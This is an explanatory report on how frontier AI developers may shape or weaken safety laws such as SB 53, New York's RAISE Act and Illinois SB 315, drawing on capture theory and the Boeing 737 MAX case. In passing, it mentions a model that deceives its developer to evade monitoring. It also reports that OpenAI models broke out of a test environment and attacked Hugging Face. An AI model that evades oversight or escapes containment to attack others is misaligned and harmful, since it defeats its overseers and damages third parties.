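# How regulated AI developers can shape or repurpose safety rules to serve commercial interests

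## Which safety rules bind AI developers, and when does influence on them become capture?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For several years, they managed the most serious risks of these models largely under promises they wrote themselves. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now made parts of those promises law. The laws cover rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They rely mainly on disclosure, requiring developers to publish how they handle these risks and report serious incidents to an authority.

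Developers lobby over the wording of these laws, supply much of the technical knowledge behind them, and decide from day to day what compliance looks like. This may let a firm bend a safety rule to its own commercial advantage. Social scientists call it regulatory capture when industry influence on the people who make or enforce rules produces an outcome against the public interest, but people in AI policy often use the term much more narrowly.

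### Four laws and their duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are covered developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

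Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has reached a capability threshold (the level of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards) and what the company does then. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. A system card, the technical report that developers already publish at a launch, can serve as this report. Because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

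SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model assists with weapons, commits a cyberattack or crime without supervision, or escapes control. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

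Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's text closely, often word for word, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules, which could matter more in the long run than the deadline.

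In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

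The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Independent experts consulted developers and others before drafting a Code of Practice in 2025 that turns these duties into detailed commitments. Companies that voluntarily sign the Code can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't sign must satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

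| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California Legislature | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incident reports in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York State Senate | Same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement on ownership | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
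| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| AI Act, European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, serious-incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission power to fine since August 2026 |

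Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect so far. It took effect at the start of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, as Keith noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Most of the observable evidence about compliance with American frontier-AI law therefore comes from one state and covers less than a year.

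The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest that can face the main penalty, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, though the cap applies to each violation, so fines for several failures could add up. All three states also apply the main penalty only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must report incidents, but these provisions set no fine for failing to do so.

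### What the developer decides for itself

None of the state laws names a test that a developer must run or a level of danger at which it must stop. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including how it sets its own capability thresholds. One company could promise to withhold any model that passes a stated score on a weapons test until two outside teams have checked the safeguards, while another could promise to weigh test results alongside other relevant evidence. Both would have published an approach. But because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, the first would be exposed to a penalty that the second would rarely risk. New York's version requires the framework to describe these matters "in detail", which gives officials slightly stronger grounds for objecting to a vague one.

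Under all three state laws, a developer can also change its promises without anyone's approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so the public may learn of the change after the company has begun to act on it.

Developers also have discretion over testing. The transparency report summarises whatever assessments the developer's own framework provides for. It must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require their involvement. The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities during a test. The Illinois audit will narrow this discretion only somewhat, because auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute and has working internal controls. They could still give a clean report to a company that faithfully follows a weak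 framework.

Members of the public may report incidents, but the developer is usually the first to know the facts and so the first to judge whether they meet the definition. For instance, a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people inside a company could disagree about whether it does, and the company has a stake in the answer.

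Some of this discretion is justified. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a threshold that looked sensible in 2025 might be useless by 2027. A legislature that wrote the tests into statute would have to keep amending it. The discretion also has limits, since a company that describes its practices falsely breaks the law, and its safety staff are protected if they disclose this.

SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so complying with it doesn't generally protect a company from liability under them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another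 AI company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which are general legal tools not designed for AI. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

### When influence becomes capture

Discretion of this kind creates an opportunity for capture but does not prove it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted a definition of capture from the social science literature. It requires a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The harm may lie in the content of a rule, its enforcement or the institutions that regulate. The influence may be direct, as with lobbying, donations, jobs for former officials or control over what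 officials know, or indirect, through academics, journalists or think tanks that policymakers listen to.

Each condition rules out cases that are not capture. If developers persuade a legislature to give whistleblowers better protection and the public is safer for it, they have influenced the law but not captured the legislature. If legislators, with no prompting from industry, choose a computing threshold that new training methods soon make useless, the rule fails because of an honest mistake. A company that lobbies hard for a harmful change and loses has not captured the regulator either.

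The test for capture is hard to apply to New York's fines. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026), the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The cut appears to benefit the industry, but calling it capture requires showing that it leaves the public worse off. That seems plausible if the larger fines would have deterred more misconduct. It is less clear if companies fear bad publicity far more than either fine, or if a regime that matches California's is easier to enforce.

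One would also have to show that the companies caused the cut. Hochul had her own reason for wanting amendments. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That complaint about clarity does not obviously explain a smaller fine. The wish to align with California explains it better. Lobbyists may have suggested aligning with California, or she may have decided on it without them. The size of the cut cannot show which happened, but evidence about who asked for what, and when, would help.

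A deeper difficulty with the harm condition is that people disagree about what the public interest in AI is. Wei and colleagues collected 14 distinct goals from their expert interviews, including both innovation and the prevention of harm. Two people who rank those goals differently could agree on every fact about New York's fines and still disagree about whether capture had occurred. The concept can still be useful, but anyone who alleges capture should say which public goal has suffered.

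Capture does not require bad faith. An official may do as much damage by sincerely adopting the industry's view of a risk as by favoring the industry in the hope of a job there. She may adopt that view because the industry supplied nearly everything she has read about the risk. Wei and colleagues list both kinds of influence as mechanisms of capture.

### Why the companies have to be in the room

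Regulators need some contact with developers, who know things about their models that no government can find out alone. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of what companies are doing. Under the California statute, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered, and it must consider the views of industry, academics, the open-source community and government bodies. Officials would probably get the 10^26 figure in those definitions wrong if they revised it without asking anyone who trains models.

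Companies also notice when rules conflict, because they have to obey all of them at once. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said at a panel reported by Keith that some online safety laws require firms to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do so. Schruers represents an industry that would like fewer separate state regimes, but the contradiction would still be worth fixing. A legislature that ignored him because of his employer would leave it in place.

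### The popular meaning of capture

In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" usually has a narrower meaning, one that casts suspicion on companies that ask for rules. Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators have in mind a model that goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, in which established firms support strict regulation, such as licensing, because newcomers will struggle to meet it.

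Under the wider definition, a company that gets a fine reduced, an exemption inserted or a bill killed may have captured policy as thoroughly as one that gets a licensing regime enacted. The difference between the two definitions matters when assessing the laws described above, which require little and exempt companies with modest revenue from the heaviest duties. Someone who knew only the popular meaning might see no large barrier to start-ups in these laws and conclude that there was nothing to investigate.

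The narrow meaning also suits companies that would prefer no regulation at all, since it lets them describe any proposed safety rule as a rival's scheme. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such accusations, where the company making them stands to gain from being believed. That interest is a reason to check an accusation against the evidence, but not to assume it is false.

### Four commercial uses of a safety rule

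A company can put a safety rule to commercial use in at least four ways, and not all of them amount to capture.

A developer can weaken a rule by getting its text changed so that it requires less, covers fewer models or costs less to break. Examples include a higher computing threshold, an exemption or a lower fine. This usually happens before a bill passes, though a later amendment can have the same effect. The two-part test applies directly here: did the change harm the public, and did the industry bring it about?

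A developer can leave a rule's text alone and interpret it narrowly. It might decide that an alarming internal incident did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, and file no report. It might publish a framework that mentions all ten required matters but commits the company to almost nothing. The extreme case is symbolic compliance, where a company adopts the documents and offices that signal obedience without changing the conduct the law was meant to change. Narrow interpretation does not fit neatly within the definition of capture, because a company acting alone has influenced no policymaker. The company may be breaking the law, or its interpretation may be correct. It becomes capture when the industry persuades the officials who enforce the rule to accept an interpretation that defeats the rule's purpose.

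A company can also benefit from a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Requiring developers to publish frameworks may be an example. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily, so making them compulsory cost those companies little, while a competitor without one had to start from scratch. But the requirement applies only above $500 million in revenue, so that competitor would also be a large company. The law may also have given the public useful information about a developer that had disclosed little, and a benefit to one firm at another's expense is capture only if the public loses too.

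Finally, a company can use a mild rule to block a stricter one, often through preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the law of a lower one. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have legislated on these subjects.

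Blocking can also take a less visible form, in which meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. Under Senate Bill 3444, a separate proposal in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a broadly similar safety protocol could satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the European requirements or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Such clauses spare companies duplicate paperwork, but they also let companies avoid the stricter requirements when the substitute is weaker than the original. SB 53 guards against this for incident reporting by letting California accept a federal standard only if it is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter.

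Schruers defended the industry's call for a single national regime by telling the panel that inconsistent requirements weigh most heavily on small businesses, and that preemption for its own sake was not the aim. A national rule at least as strict as the best state law could meet that concern without lowering anyone's protection. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed a milder option, a federal floor that would let more protective state laws stand. Companies would still face some of the variation they complain about, so their responses to the two approaches offer a rough way to judge their motives. A firm that mainly wants consistency might oppose the floor but should be willing to accept a strict national standard, whereas a firm that wants lighter regulation will resist both.

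## Why do regulated firms capture rules, and under what conditions do they succeed?

Firms rarely explain in full why they prefer one version of a rule to another, so economists who study regulation have usually started from incentives, asking who gains from a rule, who loses, and which of these groups will find it worthwhile to act. This approach explains much about when industries get the rules they want. However, a firm's gain from a rule is not enough to show capture, because the same rule can also serve the public.

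### Who gains and who organises

The usual starting point is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as something industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money, and asked which regulations they would want.

Stigler thought that an industry with enough political power would try to control entry rather than seek a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms and the existing ones then have to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by 1971 had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A powerful industry might also seek help against substitute products, or legal backing for fixed prices.

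The public puts up with this because the gains are concentrated and the costs are dispersed. If a rule gives five firms $20 million a year each and costs 100 million households $2 each, the households together lose twice what the firms gain. But no household will spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $2, while each firm would spend several million dollars to keep it. Small groups can also share the cost of a campaign more easily, a point Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

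Stigler concluded more than his evidence supported. His best case was the limits that every American state set on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better. The finding about roads fits a public-interest explanation at least as well as his own, since heavy trucks do more damage to bad roads. He also tested which occupations obtained licensing laws early, but conceded that those results were "not robust".

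He also recognised limits to what an industry can get. Politicians tend to give small firms more than their market share would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. The $500 million revenue threshold in the American frontier-AI laws resembles this pattern more than a barrier protecting incumbents.

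Later economists have kept Stigler's logic but softened his claim. A ProMarket essay argues that Stigler "overclaims", mainly citing his most famous sentence. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, offers a less absolute version in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small ones, but few people would drop the requirement for that reason.

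### Sincere allies

Industries can rely on other groups to help make the case for a rule. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups did not need to conspire or even meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could support those politicians more quietly.

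The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over regulation, applies this account to AI safety, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for the law directly.

That last step doesn't follow. The public gets some safety in return for the rule's burdens, as it does with drug approval, but only if the advocates are right about the danger. Judging the coalition therefore requires judging the risk, which Yandle's theory doesn't cover. The theory also applies to the opponents of regulation. Some people sincerely believe that AI rules will stifle useful research, and their arguments help companies that simply want fewer obligations.

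Yandle's account is more useful for deciding which parts of a law to examine. Sincere advocates may care mostly that a law passes, while a company may care more about the law's definitions, exemptions and penalties. If the company gets its way on those, the advocates may celebrate a law that does much less than they hoped.

### When a costly rule pays

A bootlegger pays nothing for a Sunday closing law, but a developer that supports a safety rule usually has to obey it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman worked out when this can still be profitable in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a firm keeps its output fixed at *q*. After the rule has hit its rivals, the price at which it can sell that output rises by Δp, and its own average cost rises by ΔAC. Its profit then changes by

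q × (Δp − ΔAC).

The firm therefore gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. (It might do better still by adjusting its output, so the condition is sufficient for a gain but not always necessary.)

Suppose a large developer sells 10 million subscriptions a year at $200 each, with an average cost of $180. Its profit is $200 million. A new safety rule costs it $50 million a year, or $5 per subscription. A smaller rival earns the same $20 per subscription but has only 500,000 subscribers, and the rule costs it $10 million a year, or $20 per subscription. With its profit wiped out, the rival leaves the market. If the large developer can now charge $208 without losing sales, its profit rises to $230 million. If it can charge only $203, its profit falls to $180 million, and it would have been better off without the rule.

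In the profitable case, customers pay $80 million more, of which $50 million covers compliance and $30 million is extra profit. Whether the public is worse off depends on how much safety the $50 million bought and how much customers valued having the rival in the market.

The example also shows that the condition is hard to meet. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. This fixed cost does not make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so rivals that stay in the market have little reason to raise their prices. The large firm gains only if the cost drives some rivals out or keeps new ones from starting. Anyone who accuses a developer of supporting a safety rule to gain this advantage should be able to point to companies that left, or that would probably have entered without the rule.

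### When a weak rule pays

A developer may also gain by moving the cost of safety onto its business customers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model this as a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. Each can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

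An earlier preprint of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows the effect most clearly, in a version of its model where only safety matters. Suppose that revenue equals the product's final level of safety, that the companies split the revenue equally, and that raising safety by some amount costs the square of that amount. Without regulation, the developer brings the model's safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

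Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it had already reached, and places the duty on the specialist alone. The developer knows that the specialist must meet this requirement whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist does all the work, at a cost of 0.240, and receives 0.245 in revenue, which leaves just enough profit to keep it in business. The developer also receives 0.245 but spends nothing. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49 and removed nearly all of the specialist's profit.

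By the same arithmetic, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and the worst floor in that range reduces safety by almost a quarter. A floor above 0.5 cannot reduce safety. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so without a rule. This gives companies a reason other than capture to ask for regulation.

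The 2026 paper adds investment in performance to the model and finds the same effect whenever costs are quadratic and the companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. It also finds that backfiring never occurs when the regulator targets only the developer. When the companies can renegotiate how they share revenue, backfiring still occurs in the simulations, but only in a narrow range and with modest losses of safety. Laufer and colleagues present all these results as proof that the effect can exist and do not claim to have measured it in any real market.

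Several assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI law. In the game, safety is a single number, compliance is certain, and the rule is imposed from outside, so nobody lobbies. The game also assumes that customers pay more for safer products, which is plausible for a medical chatbot that might give bad advice but less plausible for catastrophic risks, where most of the victims would have no part in the transaction. If customers pay nothing for protection against such risks, the companies in this game would not invest in it without regulation, so a weak minimum standard would have no investment to reduce.

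The laws in California, New York and Illinois place their duties on the developer, so they don't create the arrangement that backfires. The result is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. A developer that argues for such rules may have good reasons, but on this analysis it may also have a financial one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as a central debate in the field, and argues for regulating large developers as entities instead.

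### Six conditions that favour capture

These theories explain why a firm might want to bend a rule. To succeed, it also needs an opportunity, and officials or legislators who do not stop it. Six conditions make this more likely:

1. Officials know much less than the firm does. They then have to rely on it for the facts, and it can choose which facts to supply.
2. The industry has few firms. They can agree on what they want and share the cost of getting it, and a regulator has few other places to go for advice.
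3. Each firm has a great deal at stake in the details, while each member of the public has little.
4. The standard is vague. The firm can then adopt a convenient reading without clearly breaking the law, and an official can accept it without clearly failing in her duty.
5. The regulator delegates the checking to the firm, or to someone whom the firm pays. This can turn a gap in officials' knowledge into a permanent one, because they stop doing the work through which they would have learned.
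6. Officials expect to work for the industry later. They have a reason to avoid making enemies there, even if no one ever mentions a job.

None of these requires bribery, although bribery does occur. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* recounts that before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, staff at the agency that oversaw offshore drilling had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies they regulated. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) identifies control of the agenda as another route that needs no corruption.

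An industry is likely to find it harder to capture rules that would hurt another well-organised group. Stigler found that people in licensed occupations worked for businesses less often than people in unlicensed ones, and he reasoned that business employers had both the motive and the means to resist licensing.

### Does AI safety regulation meet the conditions?

Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, by which he means that powerful organisations would use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises Metcalf's reasons as rapid innovation, information asymmetry and the concentration of resources.

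Information asymmetry is the strongest of these, because a state official has no independent way to discover what a developer's own tests missed. Rapid innovation makes this worse, because an official's knowledge of last year's models soon becomes outdated, and it also gives legislators a reason to keep standards vague.

The effect of concentration is less clear. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which should make it easier for them to organise, but they are also fierce rivals. The R Street Institute cites research in which the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind. A company that expects to lose from a rival's preferred rule has good reason to tell legislators what is wrong with it. Rivals might still unite where their interests coincide, such as on lower fines or weaker incident reporting. The industry is therefore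 likely to have more success in weakening rules for everybody than in designing rules that favour one member.

Public attention also complicates Metcalf's case. Stigler's theory relies on voters who neither know nor care about the rule, but 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high in a Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute. Legislators who openly abandoned AI safety might lose votes at the next election. But people can worry about AI without following the definition of a "critical safety incident" through three drafts of a bill. Public concern probably makes a law more likely to pass, but does much less to protect its details.

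The remaining conditions are partly met. Developers do most of the checking themselves, and even the outside auditors in Illinois will be paid by the companies they audit. It is harder to establish whether officials hope for jobs at AI companies. The salaries would tempt many people, but that isn't evidence that any official changed a decision because of them.

On balance, Metcalf is right that AI safety rules are vulnerable to capture. What should replace or protect them is a separate question. Dickinson prefers general law, such as liability for harm, and the R Street Institute prefers private governance. Either might avoid some of the dangers of a specialised regulator, but courts and private certifiers would also depend on developers for most of the facts.

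### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a well-documented case where most of these conditions held. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything. Congress has long allowed it to delegate work to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing's managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 of them.

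Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, so that airlines would not have to retrain their pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training proved necessary. To match their handling, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose of the plane down without any command from the pilot. The early design acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that sets the plane's pitch, about four times as far. A fault in a single sensor could activate it.

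The FAA kept the final decision on the aircraft's certificate and on pilot training. It delegated most of the detailed approvals, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Those employees approved Boeing's analysis of its own software.

The FAA officials who decided on training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had made it more powerful. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report of September 2020 that some of the Boeing employees with delegated authority had known about this test and had not told the FAA. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in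 October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

Vague standards mattered less here than they might in AI, because aviation guidance gives a number for how rare a catastrophic failure must be. But Boeing's classification of the failure depended on its own assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A precise standard gives limited protection if the regulated firm also provides the inputs and checks the calculation.

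Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who exercises delegated authority. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and their managers may not interfere with employees acting for the FAA. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still could not do all the work itself. In February 2024, an expert panel that the Act created reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against employees acting for the FAA.

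### What would establish capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn against diagnosing capture too quickly. In their view, scholars and commentators often infer capture from facts that are consistent with it but do not establish it, such as industry lobbying, a former official taking an industry job, or a rule that turned out to suit a large firm. Critics then tend to treat capture as all or nothing and conclude that the public would be better off without the regulator.

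Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, has consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards its own. This is stricter than the two-part test of harm and influence because it adds intent and a pattern over time. To establish capture, a researcher must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that the claim could be proved wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought the change and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

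Their standard distinguishes deceiving a regulator from capturing it. When Boeing staff withheld information about the expansion of MCAS, the FAA made a bad decision because it lacked the facts, which does not necessarily mean it had come to serve Boeing. Even the deception was hard to prove against individuals. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

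Other evidence points more directly to capture. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. Those managers sided with the company despite having the facts. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had also pushed for a law encouraging more delegation, which Congress passed weeks before the first crash.

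Even so, this was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which industry influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it. Very few passengers would have been safer in 2018 if the FAA had not existed. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the regulator. Abolishing it may be justified in cases of strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all.

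Claims about the AI industry do not always meet this standard. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and searched for them in 100 news articles. They counted 249 instances and concluded that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency. The most common categories were shaping public narratives and the "elusion" of laws such as those on privacy, copyright and antitrust. The count is good evidence that journalists often report such behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour changed a rule. A company can argue that regulation stifles innovation without persuading anyone, or break a privacy law without influencing any policymaker.

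Demanding complete proof is also risky, because firms hold much of the relevant evidence and most successful capture would be excused. The 737 MAX record is detailed largely because two planes crashed and Congress then obtained Boeing's internal documents. Someone investigating an AI safety law would usually have only successive drafts of the bill, lobbying records, letters from companies, and the advice that officials received from their own staff. If a company asked for a specific change, the staff advised against it, and the legislature adopted it without a convincing reason of its own, that would be substantial evidence of capture even without a confession.

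## How do developers change a safety law while it is being written?

A developer that wants a less strict safety law has its best chance of getting one before the law passes, while the text can still change. Outsiders can observe this stage fairly well, at least in California, where committee staff analyse successive versions of a bill and print long extracts from the letters for and against it. With those documents, they can compare what the industry asked for with what legislators gave it, from the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 to the one he signed a year later. The European Union's Code of Practice also went through several public drafts, but it is harder to tell why the text changed.

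### The bill that failed

SB 1047 would have controlled what developers did as well as what they published. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that followed, describes what SB 1047 required. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and assess before release whether it could cause critical harm. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and a new state board could have changed which models the law covered.

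The bill allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation that caused or imminently threatened harm, and up to 30% for later ones. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been above $10 million.

The largest developers disagreed about this bill. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and offered support if he amended it. It wanted the state to act mainly after a harm had occurred rather than penalise inadequate precautions in advance, and it wanted him to drop a proposed new agency. In August Wiener dropped the agency, though he kept the board, and restricted the attorney general's power to sue before any harm. He publicly acknowledged adopting several of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits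 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks, and Meta that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it applied strict standards to any large model, even if it was used for something harmless, while leaving out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. But he agreed that California needed rules with real consequences, and he asked a group of experts to propose some. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and risk assessments by independent third parties.

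### Stronger in July, weaker in September

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started out much weaker. The version of early July 2025 did not ban any models or require a shutdown capability or an audit. The Assembly's privacy committee strengthened it on 16 July, when Wiener agreed to require yearly audits from 2030 and to make developers publish their capability thresholds and tell the attorney general when a model first crossed one. The committee approved the bill by nine votes to none over renewed industry objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

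Seven weeks later, Wiener reversed much of this. The California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes made by the 5 September amendments, starting with the removal of the audits. The table below compares some of the main provisions of the three versions.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain its decision to release | Developer must summarise its risk assessments |
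| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Outside audit | Required | Required yearly from 2030 | Not required |
| Who can change the law's coverage | State board | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million per violation |

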